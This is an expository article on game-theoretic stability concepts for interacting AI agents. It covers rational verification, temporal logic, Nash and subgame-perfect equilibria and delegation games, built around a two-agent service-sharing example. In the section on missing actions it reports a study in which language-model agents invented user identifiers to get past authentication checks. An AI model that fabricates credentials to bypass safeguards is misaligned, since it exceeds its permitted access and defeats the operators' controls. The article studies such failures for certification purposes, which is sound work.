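# Stability concepts for deployments of self-interested AI agents

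## What it means for a group of AI agents to be stable

In game theory, a group of AI agents is stable when no agent could better serve its own objective by changing how it acts while the others carry on as before. An AI agent here is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that plans, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. Stability becomes a question when agents from different developers, acting for different users, interact in one system. For example, two people's booking agents may query the same airline at the same moment, and neither has instructions to leave a seat for the other. Such agents are called self-interested because each pursues an objective that a developer or user gave it rather than the group's, whether or not the software has selfish motives.

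Stable behaviour is not necessarily good behaviour. A group can settle into a pattern that serves nobody but that no member can improve by acting alone, like drivers who have all entered a junction and block one another. Anyone who has to vouch for a shared system therefore checks both whether the joint behaviour is stable and whether it has some required property, for instance that every agent keeps getting answers. A certificate records the resulting claim, the kind of stability behind it, the evidence and the assumptions.

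### Where agents of different owners meet

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for the Australian government. The paper sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and no central authority vouches for either side. The paper lists divergent incentives as a source of failure in federated and open environments, because no single owner there can reprogram whichever agent's objective causes the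 trouble.

Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. Most ran productivity agents for their own staff, or tightly restricted agents that answered customers. Agents working for different employees still encountered each other through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents had begun to use companies' customer services. The sample is small and the market changes quickly, so the findings may not generalise or last, but they suggest that agents will often meet without anyone having planned it.

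Testing each agent alone does not show whether the group is stable. Reid and colleagues argue that failures in multi-agent systems cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance has to address the system of interacting agents. They add that copies of one agent share its flaws and can fail together, so quickly that people have little time to step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, also found that interactions between agents bring risks beyond those of single agents.

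Standards bodies have begun to address the risks of interaction among agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats multi-agent threats as a separate domain in its request for information on agent security. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns in its 2026 framework for agentic AI that coordination among agents can have unpredictable and cascading effects. The threats listed by the Chinese standards committee TC260 include resource overload and deadlock caused by conflict. Game theory can describe both problems exactly, since every agent involved may be doing just what its user asked.

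### Model checking and three kinds of claim

Computer scientists have long had methods for showing that a single system behaves as its designer intended. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues consider model checking the most successful of these (*Rational Verification*, 2016). An engineer models the system as a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, and writes the desired property as a formula. An algorithm then determines whether the model satisfies the formula. If it does not, most tools return a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of steps that breaks the property.

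An engineer can model a group of agents in the same way, as programs that can each take several actions at each step. The model then contains every combination of choices. Wooldridge and colleagues accept this as legitimate but think it leaves out a lot, because some of those combinations would never occur if each agent pursued its own objective. Their example is the auction site eBay, where sellers set a deadline and many bidders wait until the last possible moment to bid, a practice called sniping. A model of all possible bids includes sniping along with every other pattern of bidding, but it gives no reason to expect sniping because it omits the bidders' preferences.

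A certifier can make more than one kind of claim about a required property. An *all-runs claim* is that the property holds whatever the agents do, within the limits of their programs. This is the kind of claim that ordinary model checking supports.

A *worst-case claim* concerns one agent or component whose behaviour the certifier knows. Under such a claim, the property holds as long as this component follows its strategy, whatever everyone else does. The formal model treats the rest of the world as a single opponent whose only aim is to break the property. Brice (2026) gives the example of a hydroelectric dam in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*. The controller decides when to release water, and the opponent decides the weather and the demand for power. In his simplified model, a single rainfall can turn a high water level into a flood before the controller can act, so the controller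 must release water whenever the alternative is to let the level stay high. Another example is a hospital lift, which should eventually reach any floor whose button is pressed, even while a child keeps pressing the button for another floor.

The same caution gives an absurd result for a self-driving car. Brice supposes that the car's first priority is to cause no death, whether of its passenger or of anyone nearby, and its second is to get from one place to another in reasonable time. If we also assume that every other driver is hostile, they might all conspire to kill the passenger, so the best strategy is to keep the car locked in the garage. The analysis is correct but useless, because other drivers have destinations of their own. A car that could rely on this would be able to leave the garage.

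An *equilibrium claim* takes that information into account. It is true if the property holds on the runs that agents produce when each acts sensibly for its own objective, as game theory defines "sensibly". Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification for Nash and Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, defend this weaker standard, arguing that people seldom need a system to be correct in all circumstances, only when the agents around it act in line with their objectives. They add that it is hard to write down how a human or a complex robot will behave step by step, while identifying their goals may be easier.

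The claims differ in strength. A property that holds on every possible run also holds on every equilibrium run. A worst-case guarantee extends to an equilibrium only if the component that provides it keeps to its strategy there; otherwise the equilibrium may lack the property. An equilibrium claim implies neither of the others. It gives no protection against an agent that acts against its own objective through a fault or sabotage, and whether real AI agents are rational enough for it to apply needs to be tested. The worst-case standard is justified for a hospital lift, but it will often be impossible to meet in a marketplace full of strangers' agents, because almost any useful outcome there depends on what the other agents do.

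### Strategies, runs and temporal logic

One example can illustrate the few terms needed to make equilibrium claims. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) describes a file-sharing network with two agents, 0 and 1. In each round, each agent decides whether to try to upload and whether to try to download. An agent can download only if the other uploads. Each wants to download again and again, and neither gains from uploading.

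A *strategy* is a rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed so far. One strategy in the file-sharing network is tit for tat, in which an agent uploads in the first round and then copies whatever the other agent did in the previous round. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib et al., 2022) represents strategies as finite-state machines, which are rules that need only a limited memory. Tit for tat, for example, requires remembering only the other agent's last action.

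A *strategy profile* contains one strategy for every agent, and a *run* is the sequence of states that a profile produces. If the strategies involve no randomness, each profile produces exactly one run from a given starting point. For example, if two agents both play tit for tat and always try to download, both upload and download in every round of the resulting run.

Runs in this theory are infinite. Real systems eventually stop, but Brice points out that it is hard to set an upper limit on the number of requests a system will receive in its lifetime, and a property that must hold for every request is simpler to state without a limit.

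*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for statements about runs. Amir Pnueli proposed it in the 1970s as a way to specify what programs should do. It adds a few operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬), and three patterns do most of the work in what follows:

| Formula | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds in every round | G ¬crash: the system never crashes |
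| F p | p holds in some round, now or later | F delivered: the parcel arrives at some point |
| G F p | p holds infinitely often | G F backup: however long the system has run, another backup is still to come |

The formula F p is true at round t if p holds at some round t′ ≥ t. G F p requires this for every t, so p must hold infinitely often. F G p instead requires that p holds in every round from some point on. In the file-sharing network, d₀ means "agent 0 tries to download" and u₁ means "agent 1 tries to upload", and agent 0's goal is G F (d₀ ∧ u₁).

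A *goal* is what one agent wants from the run. When the goal is an LTL formula, the agent prefers any run that satisfies the formula to any run that does not, and is indifferent between runs that both satisfy it or both fail to. Gutierrez and colleagues write this as a payoff of 1 or 0. This is a severe simplification, because an agent with the goal G F (d₀ ∧ u₁) gets the same payoff whether it downloads every round or at intervals that grow longer without end.

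### Nash equilibrium, E-Nash and A-Nash

A *deviation* is a change of strategy by one agent, or by a group, while the others keep theirs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile from which no single agent gains by deviating. In symbols, let σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) be the profile, and write (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) for the same profile with agent i's strategy replaced by σ′ᵢ. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative σ′ᵢ,

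payᵢ(σ) ≥ payᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ).

When an agent's payoff is 1 if the run satisfies its goal and 0 otherwise, we only need to check the condition for agents that miss their goals, because agents that achieve them have nothing left to gain. The strategy profile meets the condition if no agent that missed its goal could have achieved it by changing its own strategy while all other agents kept theirs.

The file-sharing network has a Nash equilibrium in which both agents reach their goals and another in which both fail. In the first, both play tit for tat, and neither can gain by deviating because each already reaches its goal. In the second, each agent never uploads, whatever the other does. Neither can then download, and neither can change this by switching strategy alone, because each agent's downloads depend on the other's uploads.

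This is why a question about equilibria comes in two forms. *E-Nash* is the question of whether the required property holds on at least one Nash equilibrium run, and *A-Nash* is the question of whether it holds on every one. If the network is required to let both agents download infinitely often, the answer to E-Nash is yes, because of tit for tat, and the answer to A-Nash is no, because of the pair that never uploads. A property holds on all equilibrium runs exactly when its negation holds on none, so the answer to A-Nash for a property is always the opposite of the answer to E-Nash for its negation.

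A certifier who gets a yes to E-Nash knows that the good outcome is compatible with everyone's self-interest, but something still has to bring the agents to that particular profile. Fisman and colleagues mention that a published standard can do this. A programmer who implements a protocol from a recognised authority tends to assume that the other programs follow it too, and if the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, she has no incentive to depart from it. A yes to A-Nash means that the good outcome occurs in every equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one the agents reach. However, the answer is trivially yes if the system has no Nash equilibrium. Wooldridge and colleagues call such a system inherently unstable, because whatever the agents do, at least one of them would have done better to act differently.

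### How rational verification arose

*Rational verification* means checking whether a property holds on some or all of the runs that equilibria produce. It grew out of program synthesis, which aims to construct a correct system automatically from its specification instead of checking a system after it is written. The synthesis problem goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, and Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave it its modern form, with specifications in LTL. In their version, the system must meet its specification for every possible input, as though the environment were hostile.

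Fisman and colleagues objected that the environment of a modern system often consists of other systems with their own objectives. Their file-sharing example shows what a designer loses by assuming that the environment is hostile. Agent 0 cannot guarantee its downloads against an arbitrary agent 1, which may never upload. But if agent 1 also wants to download infinitely often, tit for tat is enough, because agent 1 can then reach its goal only by uploading infinitely often, which lets agent 0 download infinitely often too.

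As they defined it, *rational synthesis* takes one LTL formula for the system and one for each agent around it, and produces a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for every agent. The resulting run must satisfy the system's formula, and the agents' strategies must form an equilibrium of the game that remains once the system's strategy is fixed. The equilibrium condition does not apply to the system, because its designer controls it. Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger had earlier brought rational environments into LTL synthesis, but only for three players, one of them a fair scheduler.

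Wooldridge and colleagues turned from constructing systems to checking them, and introduced rational verification as a counterpart to model checking for agents with different owners. They argue that the classical idea of correctness does not fit such a system because no single specification applies to the whole. In their view, an agent is correct if it acts rationally for the objective its owner gave it. E-Nash and A-Nash are compatible with this view even though both take a single formula as input, because the formula describes a property that an outside party wants to know about the system, and no agent is at fault for ignoring it.

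A later variant suits an operator responsible for one component among many. Brice and colleagues single out one player, the Leader, whose possible strategies the certifier can describe, and ask whether the Leader's objective is met under every rational response of the other players. In the classes of game they study, this question can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether every equilibrium satisfies a specification, and vice versa, so the choice between them depends mainly on who needs the certificate.

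### The running example

The example that accompanies the rest of the discussion is smaller than any real deployment. Two agents, A and B, come from different developers, act for different users and share one service. The service could be a booking interface or any other resource that copes with one caller at a time. Time passes in rounds. In every round each agent either requests the service or waits, and the two act simultaneously. The outcome of a round depends only on the two actions:

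| | B requests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A requests** | both requests fail | A gets the service |
| **A waits** | B gets the service | nobody gets the service |

Let servedA mean that A gets the service in the current round, and let servedB mean that B does. A's goal is to get the service infinitely often, written G F servedA, and B's goal is likewise G F servedB. As in the file-sharing network, neither agent can reach its goal without the other's cooperation, but here each needs the other to stand aside rather than to contribute.

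The required property is that both agents get the service infinitely often:

G F servedA ∧ G F servedB.

The required property is the certifier's, and neither agent has it as a goal. If A gets the service in every round and B never gets it, the run completely satisfies A's goal but lacks the required property.

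## Modelling the deployment as a game

Before anyone can prove anything about A and B, a modeller has to turn the deployment into a mathematical game by deciding who the players are, what they can do, what each wants, and how much of a real agent's behaviour to include. If any of these decisions is wrong, a proof that is correct for the game may not apply to the deployment.

### Who the players are

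The player could be the developer who built an agent, the user who relies on it, or the agent itself. This choice determines what counts as a deviation. A developer deviates by releasing a new version, which may change thousands of running copies at once. A user deviates by giving new instructions or switching to another product. An agent deviates by acting differently in the shared system. Work on rational verification usually treats the agent as the player and assumes that the user delegated the goal to it. The running example does the same.

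An agent's goal may differ from what its user wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes this gap with two games that have the same strategies but separate payoffs. A *delegation game* is a triple D = (S, u, û). S contains every combination of the agents' strategies, u gives the agents' payoffs for each combination, and û gives the payoffs of their *principals*, the people they act for. The agents play the *agent game* (S, u). The principals make no moves, but the *principal game* (S, û) shows how the agents' choices affect them.

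Their example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront, and loses 3 or 2 respectively if the other car takes the same road:

| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway gives each car a higher payoff whatever the other car does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both cars take it, with an average payoff of 3. The average would be 4 with one car on each road. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation. If the passenger in car 1 prefers the sea view, there is also a failure of control, because the car pursues an objective that its passenger doesn't share. The equilibrium still correctly predicts where the cars will go, even though that passenger would prefer the other road. A certifier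 therefore needs to know the agents' objectives to predict the outcome, and the principals' objectives to judge whether it is a good one.

A stable outcome can be bad for users even when they have perfect control of their agents. Suppose each of two agents shares its own user's objectives exactly and can either cooperate or defect. Each gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both defect and each user gets 1 when 99 was possible. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily close to the full range between the best and worst payoffs. They also construct games in which, as the number of actions grows, the agents' preferences become almost identical but the loss in the only equilibrium still approaches that full range.

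Their main theorem separates the possible causes of the users' loss. Let the loss be the gap between the best average welfare the principals could have had and what they get. If the agents' payoffs are on the same relative scale as their principals', then

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w_Nash − w_approx) + (1 − CC)(w_best − w_Nash)].

Here n is the number of principals, mᵢ measures how strongly principal i cares about the outcome, and IAᵢ measures how closely the agent's goals match the principal's, from 0 (opposite) to 1 (the same). K and r are scaling constants. The three values of w are the agents' average welfare at the best outcome, at the worst Nash equilibrium, and at the worst outcome that agents this imperfect might settle on. CC measures how much the agents cooperate, from 0 to 1. If the scales differ, the bound has a further term.

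A proof that the agents play an exact Nash equilibrium rules out only the loss from imperfect play, w_Nash − w_approx. The losses from misaligned objectives and poor cooperation remain. But the loss from imperfect play can be large. However small the permitted error, there is a game in which every exact equilibrium gives all agents their best payoff, while some approximate equilibrium is almost as bad as possible.

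In a delegation game, each agent has one principal, and Sourbut and colleagues leave other arrangements to future work. But a commercial agent often answers to two parties. If A's developer earns a fee for every call while A's user wants a single booking, the modeller has to find out which objective A's training and instructions produce. A separate question, which matters when writing the certificate, is whether a user gains by telling an agent the truth about what she wants.

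### States, actions and transitions

With the players settled, the modeller describes what they can do. The standard form is a *concurrent game structure*, which Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, define as a tuple (N, (Acᵢ), St, s₀, tr). For the running example, its parts are:

| Part | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | the players | A and B |
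| Acᵢ | the actions of player i | request, wait |
| St | the states | idle, servedA, servedB, clash |
| s₀ | the initial state | idle |
| tr | the transition function, from a state and one action per player to the next state the outcome of the two actions |

In general, a player's available actions may depend on the state. Here both agents can always request or wait, and the next state records the outcome. It is clash if both request and idle if both wait. The state includes the outcome of each round because goals are formulas about the states in a run. Four states and four combinations of actions give 16 transitions.

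*From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2017) represents a strategy as a finite-state machine (Qᵢ, qᵢ⁰, δᵢ, τᵢ). Qᵢ is a finite set of memory states, and the machine starts in qᵢ⁰. The function τᵢ gives an action for each memory state, and δᵢ gives the next memory state from the current one and the other players' choices. For example, A could alternate between a memory state in which it requests and one in which it waits, whatever B does. If B alternates too but starts by waiting, they take turns, and the run is the sequence idle, servedA, servedB, servedA and so on. When the players' goals are LTL formulas, a finite machine can achieve any goal that a strategy with unlimited memory can.

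These games make the stronger assumption that every player knows the whole game, including the others' goals, and sees everything the others do. Gutierrez and colleagues admit that perfect information is too strong for many settings and offer it as a first approximation. In the running example, assuming that the agents see each other's actions is nearly harmless. If B requests and fails, A must have requested as well, and if B waits, B only needs to learn whether A got the service. With a third agent, B could infer from a failed request only that somebody else had requested. The assumption that players know each other's goals is harder to justify, since agents from different developers rarely publish them.

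Small choices about states can matter too. A modeller might merge idle and clash, because nobody gets the service in either and the same transitions lead out of both. The merged and original models are *bisimilar*, meaning that they match step by step for an observer who sees only who gets the service. Whether bisimilar models have the same Nash equilibria depends on how the theory defines strategies. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) presents a definition under which they do, and EVE, a tool that checks equilibria automatically, relies on it. Without such a guarantee, the result could depend on an arbitrary modelling choice.

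### Describing larger systems with Reactive Modules

Listing every state by hand soon becomes impractical. *Reactive Modules* is a modelling language in which each agent is a short program, and two established model checkers, MOCHA and PRISM, use it. A module names the true-or-false variables that its agent controls, then lists *guarded commands*. Each command pairs a condition, the guard, with new values for some of those variables. When the guard is true, the agent may choose the command but need not. In the simplified version of the language that Gutierrez and colleagues use, agent A looks like this:

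```
module agentA controls a
  init
    :: true ~> a' := false
  update
    :: true ~> a' := true
    :: true ~> a' := false
```

The variable a is true when A requests the service, and a' is its value in the next state. Agent B has the same module with b in place of a. The four combinations of a and b are the four states of the concurrent game structure. servedA corresponds to a ∧ ¬b, so A's goal becomes G F (a ∧ ¬b). Twenty such agents need twenty modules, but the state graph has 2²⁰ states, just over a million. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the graph is at most exponentially larger than the description. Using the language saves the modeller work, but an algorithm may still have to process the full graph.

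Guards can also encode the rules of a shared system. Gutierrez and colleagues model three agents in a ring who pass around a token, and only the agent holding it may use a shared resource. An agent can keep the token for as long as it likes, but the others get a turn only if it passes the token on. *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, by Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, describes a version of the ring with a single template for all three agents. The guards ensure that two agents never use the resource together, whatever the agents want.

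Whether everyone gets a turn depends on the agents' goals, even when the modules are the same. If each agent wants the token infinitely often, there is a Nash equilibrium in which one agent takes the resource and never leaves, so the other two starve. If each agent wants to be outside the resource infinitely often, it can always achieve this by leaving after a while, and no agent starves in any equilibrium. A protocol designer who builds all three agents can give them the second goal, but someone certifying other people's agents has to use the goals those agents have.

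### Forms of goals

A goal that is too coarse may leave out the difference that matters to the user. The table compares four forms of A's goal on runs where A gets the service every second round, every millionth round (starting in round 1,000,000), in rounds that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), or never.

| Form of goal | Every 2nd round | Every millionth round | Rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Never |
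|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL on infinite runs: G F servedA | met | met | met | not met |
| LTL on a run of 100 rounds: F servedA | met | not met | met | not met |
| Long-run average share of rounds | 1/2 | 1/1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| G F servedA, then average share | met, 1/2 | met, 1/1,000,000 | met, 0 | not met, 0 |

As in the file-sharing network, the plain LTL goal ignores frequency, so being served every second round counts the same as being served every millionth round. A stricter goal adds a deadline. The formula G (servedA ∨ X servedA ∨ X X servedA), where the LTL operator X means "in the next round", requires that A never wait more than two rounds. But a single late answer then counts as complete failure, even after a million prompt ones.

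Many agents do one task and stop, which suggests modelling them with finite runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying and checking language-model agents, defines safety properties over finite runs because a plan is a finite sequence of actions. Formulas written for infinite runs may then need to change. On a finite run, G F servedA holds only if A gets the service in the last round, because no round follows it. The required property G F servedA ∧ G F servedB becomes impossible, since the two agents cannot both get the service in that round. It has to be replaced with something like "each agent gets the service at least ten times in 100 rounds". A finite model also leaves out what happens after its end, and agents that know which round is the last cannot respond later to what the others do in it.

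Language models choose their actions partly at random, so a modeller may use the *probability of satisfaction* as the payoff. Dantas and colleagues recommend probabilistic safety properties for this reason, such as a probability below 0.01 that an agent reads data without authenticating first. This payoff does not distinguish a harmless failure from a disastrous one, and, like plain LTL, it can fail to reflect how often an event occurs. Suppose A and B each request with probability 1/2 in every round, independently of each other and of the past. A then gets the service with probability 1/4 per round, so with probability 1 it is served infinitely often, which satisfies G F servedA. If each agent instead requests with probability one in a million, A is served extremely rarely, but the probability of satisfying G F servedA is still 1.

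A *long-run average payoff*, or mean payoff, measures how often A gets the service. If xₜ is 1 when A gets the service in round t and 0 otherwise, the payoff is the limit of (x₁ + … + x_T)/T as T grows, or the lower limit if the average never settles. No finite stretch of rounds affects this limit, so an outage of a billion rounds does not lower the payoff, and neither does an irreversible accident if the modeller represents it as one bad round. An agent that gets the service only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a payoff of 0, the same as one that never gets it.

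An agent with a combined goal, as in *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020), wants above all to satisfy its LTL formula, and then to maximise its average reward. Combined goals distinguish all four runs in the table, but they rule out trade-offs, because an agent will accept any loss of reward to satisfy its formula. They can also leave an agent without a best strategy. Suppose A wants the service infinitely often and, as a tie-breaker, wants to make as few requests as possible on average. If B always waits, a finite-state strategy that requests every two-thousandth round is better than one that requests every thousandth, and A can always improve further by requesting even less often.

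The order of the two parts also matters. If the formula comes first, a single number can represent the preference: the average, which lies between 0 and 1, plus 2 points if the formula is satisfied. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) proves that no payoff function can represent the opposite order, where the average comes first and reaching a target breaks ties. Each possible average would need its own gap between the number for missing the target and the number for reaching it. There are uncountably many possible averages, but only countably many separate gaps fit on the real line. Nash equilibrium still makes sense for agents with this preference, because it only requires that each agent can compare any two runs.

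The running example keeps G F servedA and G F servedB, which are easy to reason about. An average share is the better model when users care how often their agents get an answer.

### Reducing a language-model agent to a finite model

A and B might each be a language model that reads instructions, reasons in text, calls a booking tool and reads the reply. Dantas and colleagues estimate that such a model chooses among about 100,000 possible tokens at every step, so a game that treated each token as an action would be too large to analyse. The modeller instead treats tool calls as actions and groups them by their effect on the shared system. Every call that occupies the service becomes "request", whatever its wording. Reasoning, writing to the user and searching private notes all become "wait". The game's state excludes the conversation so far, which is kept only as the memory of the agent's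 strategy.

Dantas and colleagues describe several ways to build the finite model. AgentVerify, one of the systems they survey, puts the language model inside a finite-state machine and assumes that it could choose any permitted action at each point. AgentProof extracts a graph of steps from an agent's program. It can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it works only if the developer fixed the workflow in advance, and most deployed agents plan as they go. Other researchers use a language model to translate a written plan into a formal model. ProbGuard estimates a probabilistic model from recorded runs, which introduces the problems of learning from samples.

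In ordinary model checking, it is safe to assume that an agent could do anything its tools permit, because a property that holds on every run of a model with extra actions also holds on every run of the real system. The assumption is not safe for equilibrium claims. An extra action may destroy an equilibrium by giving one agent a profitable deviation, or create one by giving the others a way to retaliate. The model must therefore include every action the agents could actually take and no others.

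Very little research on language-model agents has reached this point. Only two of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed verify multi-agent systems, and both reduce the system to a single automaton. One checks task allocations for several manufacturing robots, and the other is AgentVerify. Neither uses a game-theoretic solution concept such as Nash equilibrium, so their results are all-runs claims. The survey probably missed some work, since Dantas and colleagues later found ten relevant papers that their main search had overlooked. Still, it suggests that equilibrium methods and language-model agents have so far developed largely separately.

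### Missing actions and wrong goals

Suppose that A and B each want the largest possible average share of the service. They take turns, and if either requests out of turn, the other requests in every round from then on. A modeller can prove that this is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent gets half the rounds, because an agent that requests out of turn loses all its later service. Now suppose A's developer has paid for priority access, so that A can make calls that succeed even when B requests. A can then get the service in every round, and B cannot prevent this. The proof is still valid for the game with two actions, but it does not apply to the deployment, where A has a third.

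Language models can find actions that nobody thought to list. Dantas and colleagues report an experiment by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) in which a safety system blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions by agents working on simulated customer-service tasks. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A modeller who had listed only "authenticate" and "do not authenticate" would have missed this. The experiment used two open-weight models and nobody has replicated it, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents. However, any agent that fills in its own tool calls can invent an identifier.

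A wrong goal does similar damage. Let A and B take turns on a fixed schedule, with the goals G F servedA and G F servedB. Both reach their goals, so neither can gain by deviating. But if A's user is a ticket reseller who profits when B's user is not served, A's real goal may be G F servedA ∧ F G ¬servedB. A can then achieve this goal by requesting in every round, because it gets the service whenever B waits and blocks B whenever B requests.

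Errors of this kind are likely when a language model translates a user's wishes into formal notation. In one test that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o produced planning problems that were formally valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do better. In a separate test of translation into temporal logic, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.11% when the system asked users to resolve ambiguities. A modeller can also ask users about concrete runs, for instance whether an answer every millionth round would be good enough for A's user.

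## Choosing a concept for deviations by one agent

The model of A and B specifies what they can do and what they want, but not what counts as stable. Nash equilibrium is the usual starting point, but it does not address several problems. Agents may rely on threats that they would never carry out. One agent may harm another without making itself worse off. An agent may have no idea what the others will do, or may face several equilibria with no way to tell which one the others expect. Game theorists have a concept for each of these problems. All the concepts below concern one agent changing its strategy alone, so groups that deviate together and agents that malfunction need separate treatment.

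### Nash equilibria of the running example

A and B have Nash equilibria, profiles from which neither gains by deviating alone, with every combination of success and failure:

| A's strategy | B's strategy | Who reaches its goal | Why nobody gains by deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| request in odd rounds | request in even rounds | both | both already succeed |
| always request | always wait | A only | B could only collide with A |
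| always wait | always request | B only | A could only collide with B |
| always request | always request | neither | an agent that stops requesting still gets nothing |

Every possible run of this game, even the one in which both agents wait forever, is the run of some Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, both agents follow the run until one of them departs from it, and from then on both request in every round. An agent that departs can get the service at most once more, in the round of its departure, because the other agent blocks it in all later rounds. Departing therefore never helps an agent reach its goal.

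For the required property, the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no, as in the file-sharing network. But the certifier is worse off here, because knowing that A and B play some Nash equilibrium gives no information about the run. A useful certificate therefore has to name a particular profile.

Each agent must also expect the others to play their strategies in that profile. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides, describes a Nash equilibrium as a steady state in which every player has correct beliefs about what the others do and responds as well as possible. If those beliefs are wrong, the concept offers little protection because, as Fisman and colleagues point out, a Nash equilibrium guarantees nothing to the other players once one player departs from its strategy.

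### Threats that an agent would not carry out

Suppose a buyer's agent has paid for goods that never arrived. It can accept the loss or dispute it. After a dispute, the seller's agent either refunds the money or closes the buyer's account. The buyer's goal is F refund, and the seller's is G open, meaning that the account stays open for ever. The table gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's:

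| | Seller would refund | Seller would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer accepts** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Buyer disputes** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the buyer disputes and the seller refunds. In another, the buyer accepts the loss because the seller would respond to a dispute by closing the account. Neither can gain by deviating from the second equilibrium, since a dispute would not get the buyer its money and the seller already has what it wants. But if the buyer did dispute, the seller would have no reason to close the account, because a refund would achieve its goal and closing would defeat it. Game theorists call such a threat *non-credible*. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) attributes these threats to Nash equilibrium letting players ignore their own objectives once play has left the expected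 run.

Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy in 1965. A *history* is a finite sequence of rounds, which may include moves that the agents' strategies would never produce. Let payᵢ(σ | h) be agent i's payoff if history h has occurred and everyone follows σ from then on. The profile σ is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if, for every history h, every agent i and every alternative σ′ᵢ,

payᵢ(σ | h) ≥ payᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ | h).

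Nash equilibrium requires this only for the empty history, at the start of the game. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not the other way round. In the dispute game, the seller's threat to close fails this requirement after the buyer disputes, because the seller gets 0 by closing and 1 by refunding. Only the equilibrium with the refund is subgame-perfect. The property F refund therefore holds on every subgame-perfect run but not on every Nash run, so if it is the required property, the certifier's answer depends on the choice of concept.

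Fisman and colleagues use the ultimatum game to illustrate the problem. Player 1 demands a share x of a prize worth 1, and player 2 either accepts and gets 1 − x or rejects, in which case both get nothing. One Nash equilibrium is for player 1 to demand everything and player 2 to reject every demand. Yet if player 1 demanded only 0.9, player 2 would lose 0.1 by rejecting. In their view, Nash equilibrium suits games in which players choose without knowing one another's choices, but agents that interact over time see what the others did in earlier rounds. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring subgame perfection, which is that threats and promises have to remain rational even after someone has deviated.

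Subgame perfection does not rule out the equilibrium in which A and B always request and nobody gets the service. Both agents ignore the history, so they face the same situation after every history and neither can gain by changing. Every equilibrium in the general construction above is also subgame-perfect, because the agents respond to a departure by both requesting for ever, which is itself an equilibrium. B's threat to block A is credible because B loses nothing by carrying it out while A is also requesting in every round.

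The concept also assumes that an agent chooses again after a deviation, but software may not. If the seller's developer has hard-coded a rule that closes every disputed account, the account will close even though a refund would serve the seller better. The certifier should then treat the seller's strategy as fixed and ask only how the buyer responds. A seller with thousands of buyers may also gain by closing one account to discourage other disputes. In that case the threat may be credible, and the mistake is modeling only one buyer.

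Evidence is harder to collect for subgame perfection than for Nash equilibrium. A log of normal operation may contain no disputes, in which case the certifier can't use it to learn how the seller would respond to one. The certifier then has to examine the agents' strategies directly or provoke disputes in tests. If a protocol leaves some choices to its implementers, there may be infinitely many strategy profiles to examine. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) shows how to check a whole set of profiles at once if a finite-state machine describes the set.

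### Harm that costs the deviator nothing

In the first profile in the table of equilibria, called *plain alternation* here, A requests in odd rounds and B in even rounds, whatever happens. As the example of the ticket reseller showed, A can starve B under such a schedule by requesting in every round, and the run still satisfies G F servedA. Plain alternation is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because A gains nothing by this deviation. But A loses nothing either, so it has no incentive to keep to its turns. A booking agent could starve B without malice, simply by retrying constantly because retries are free.

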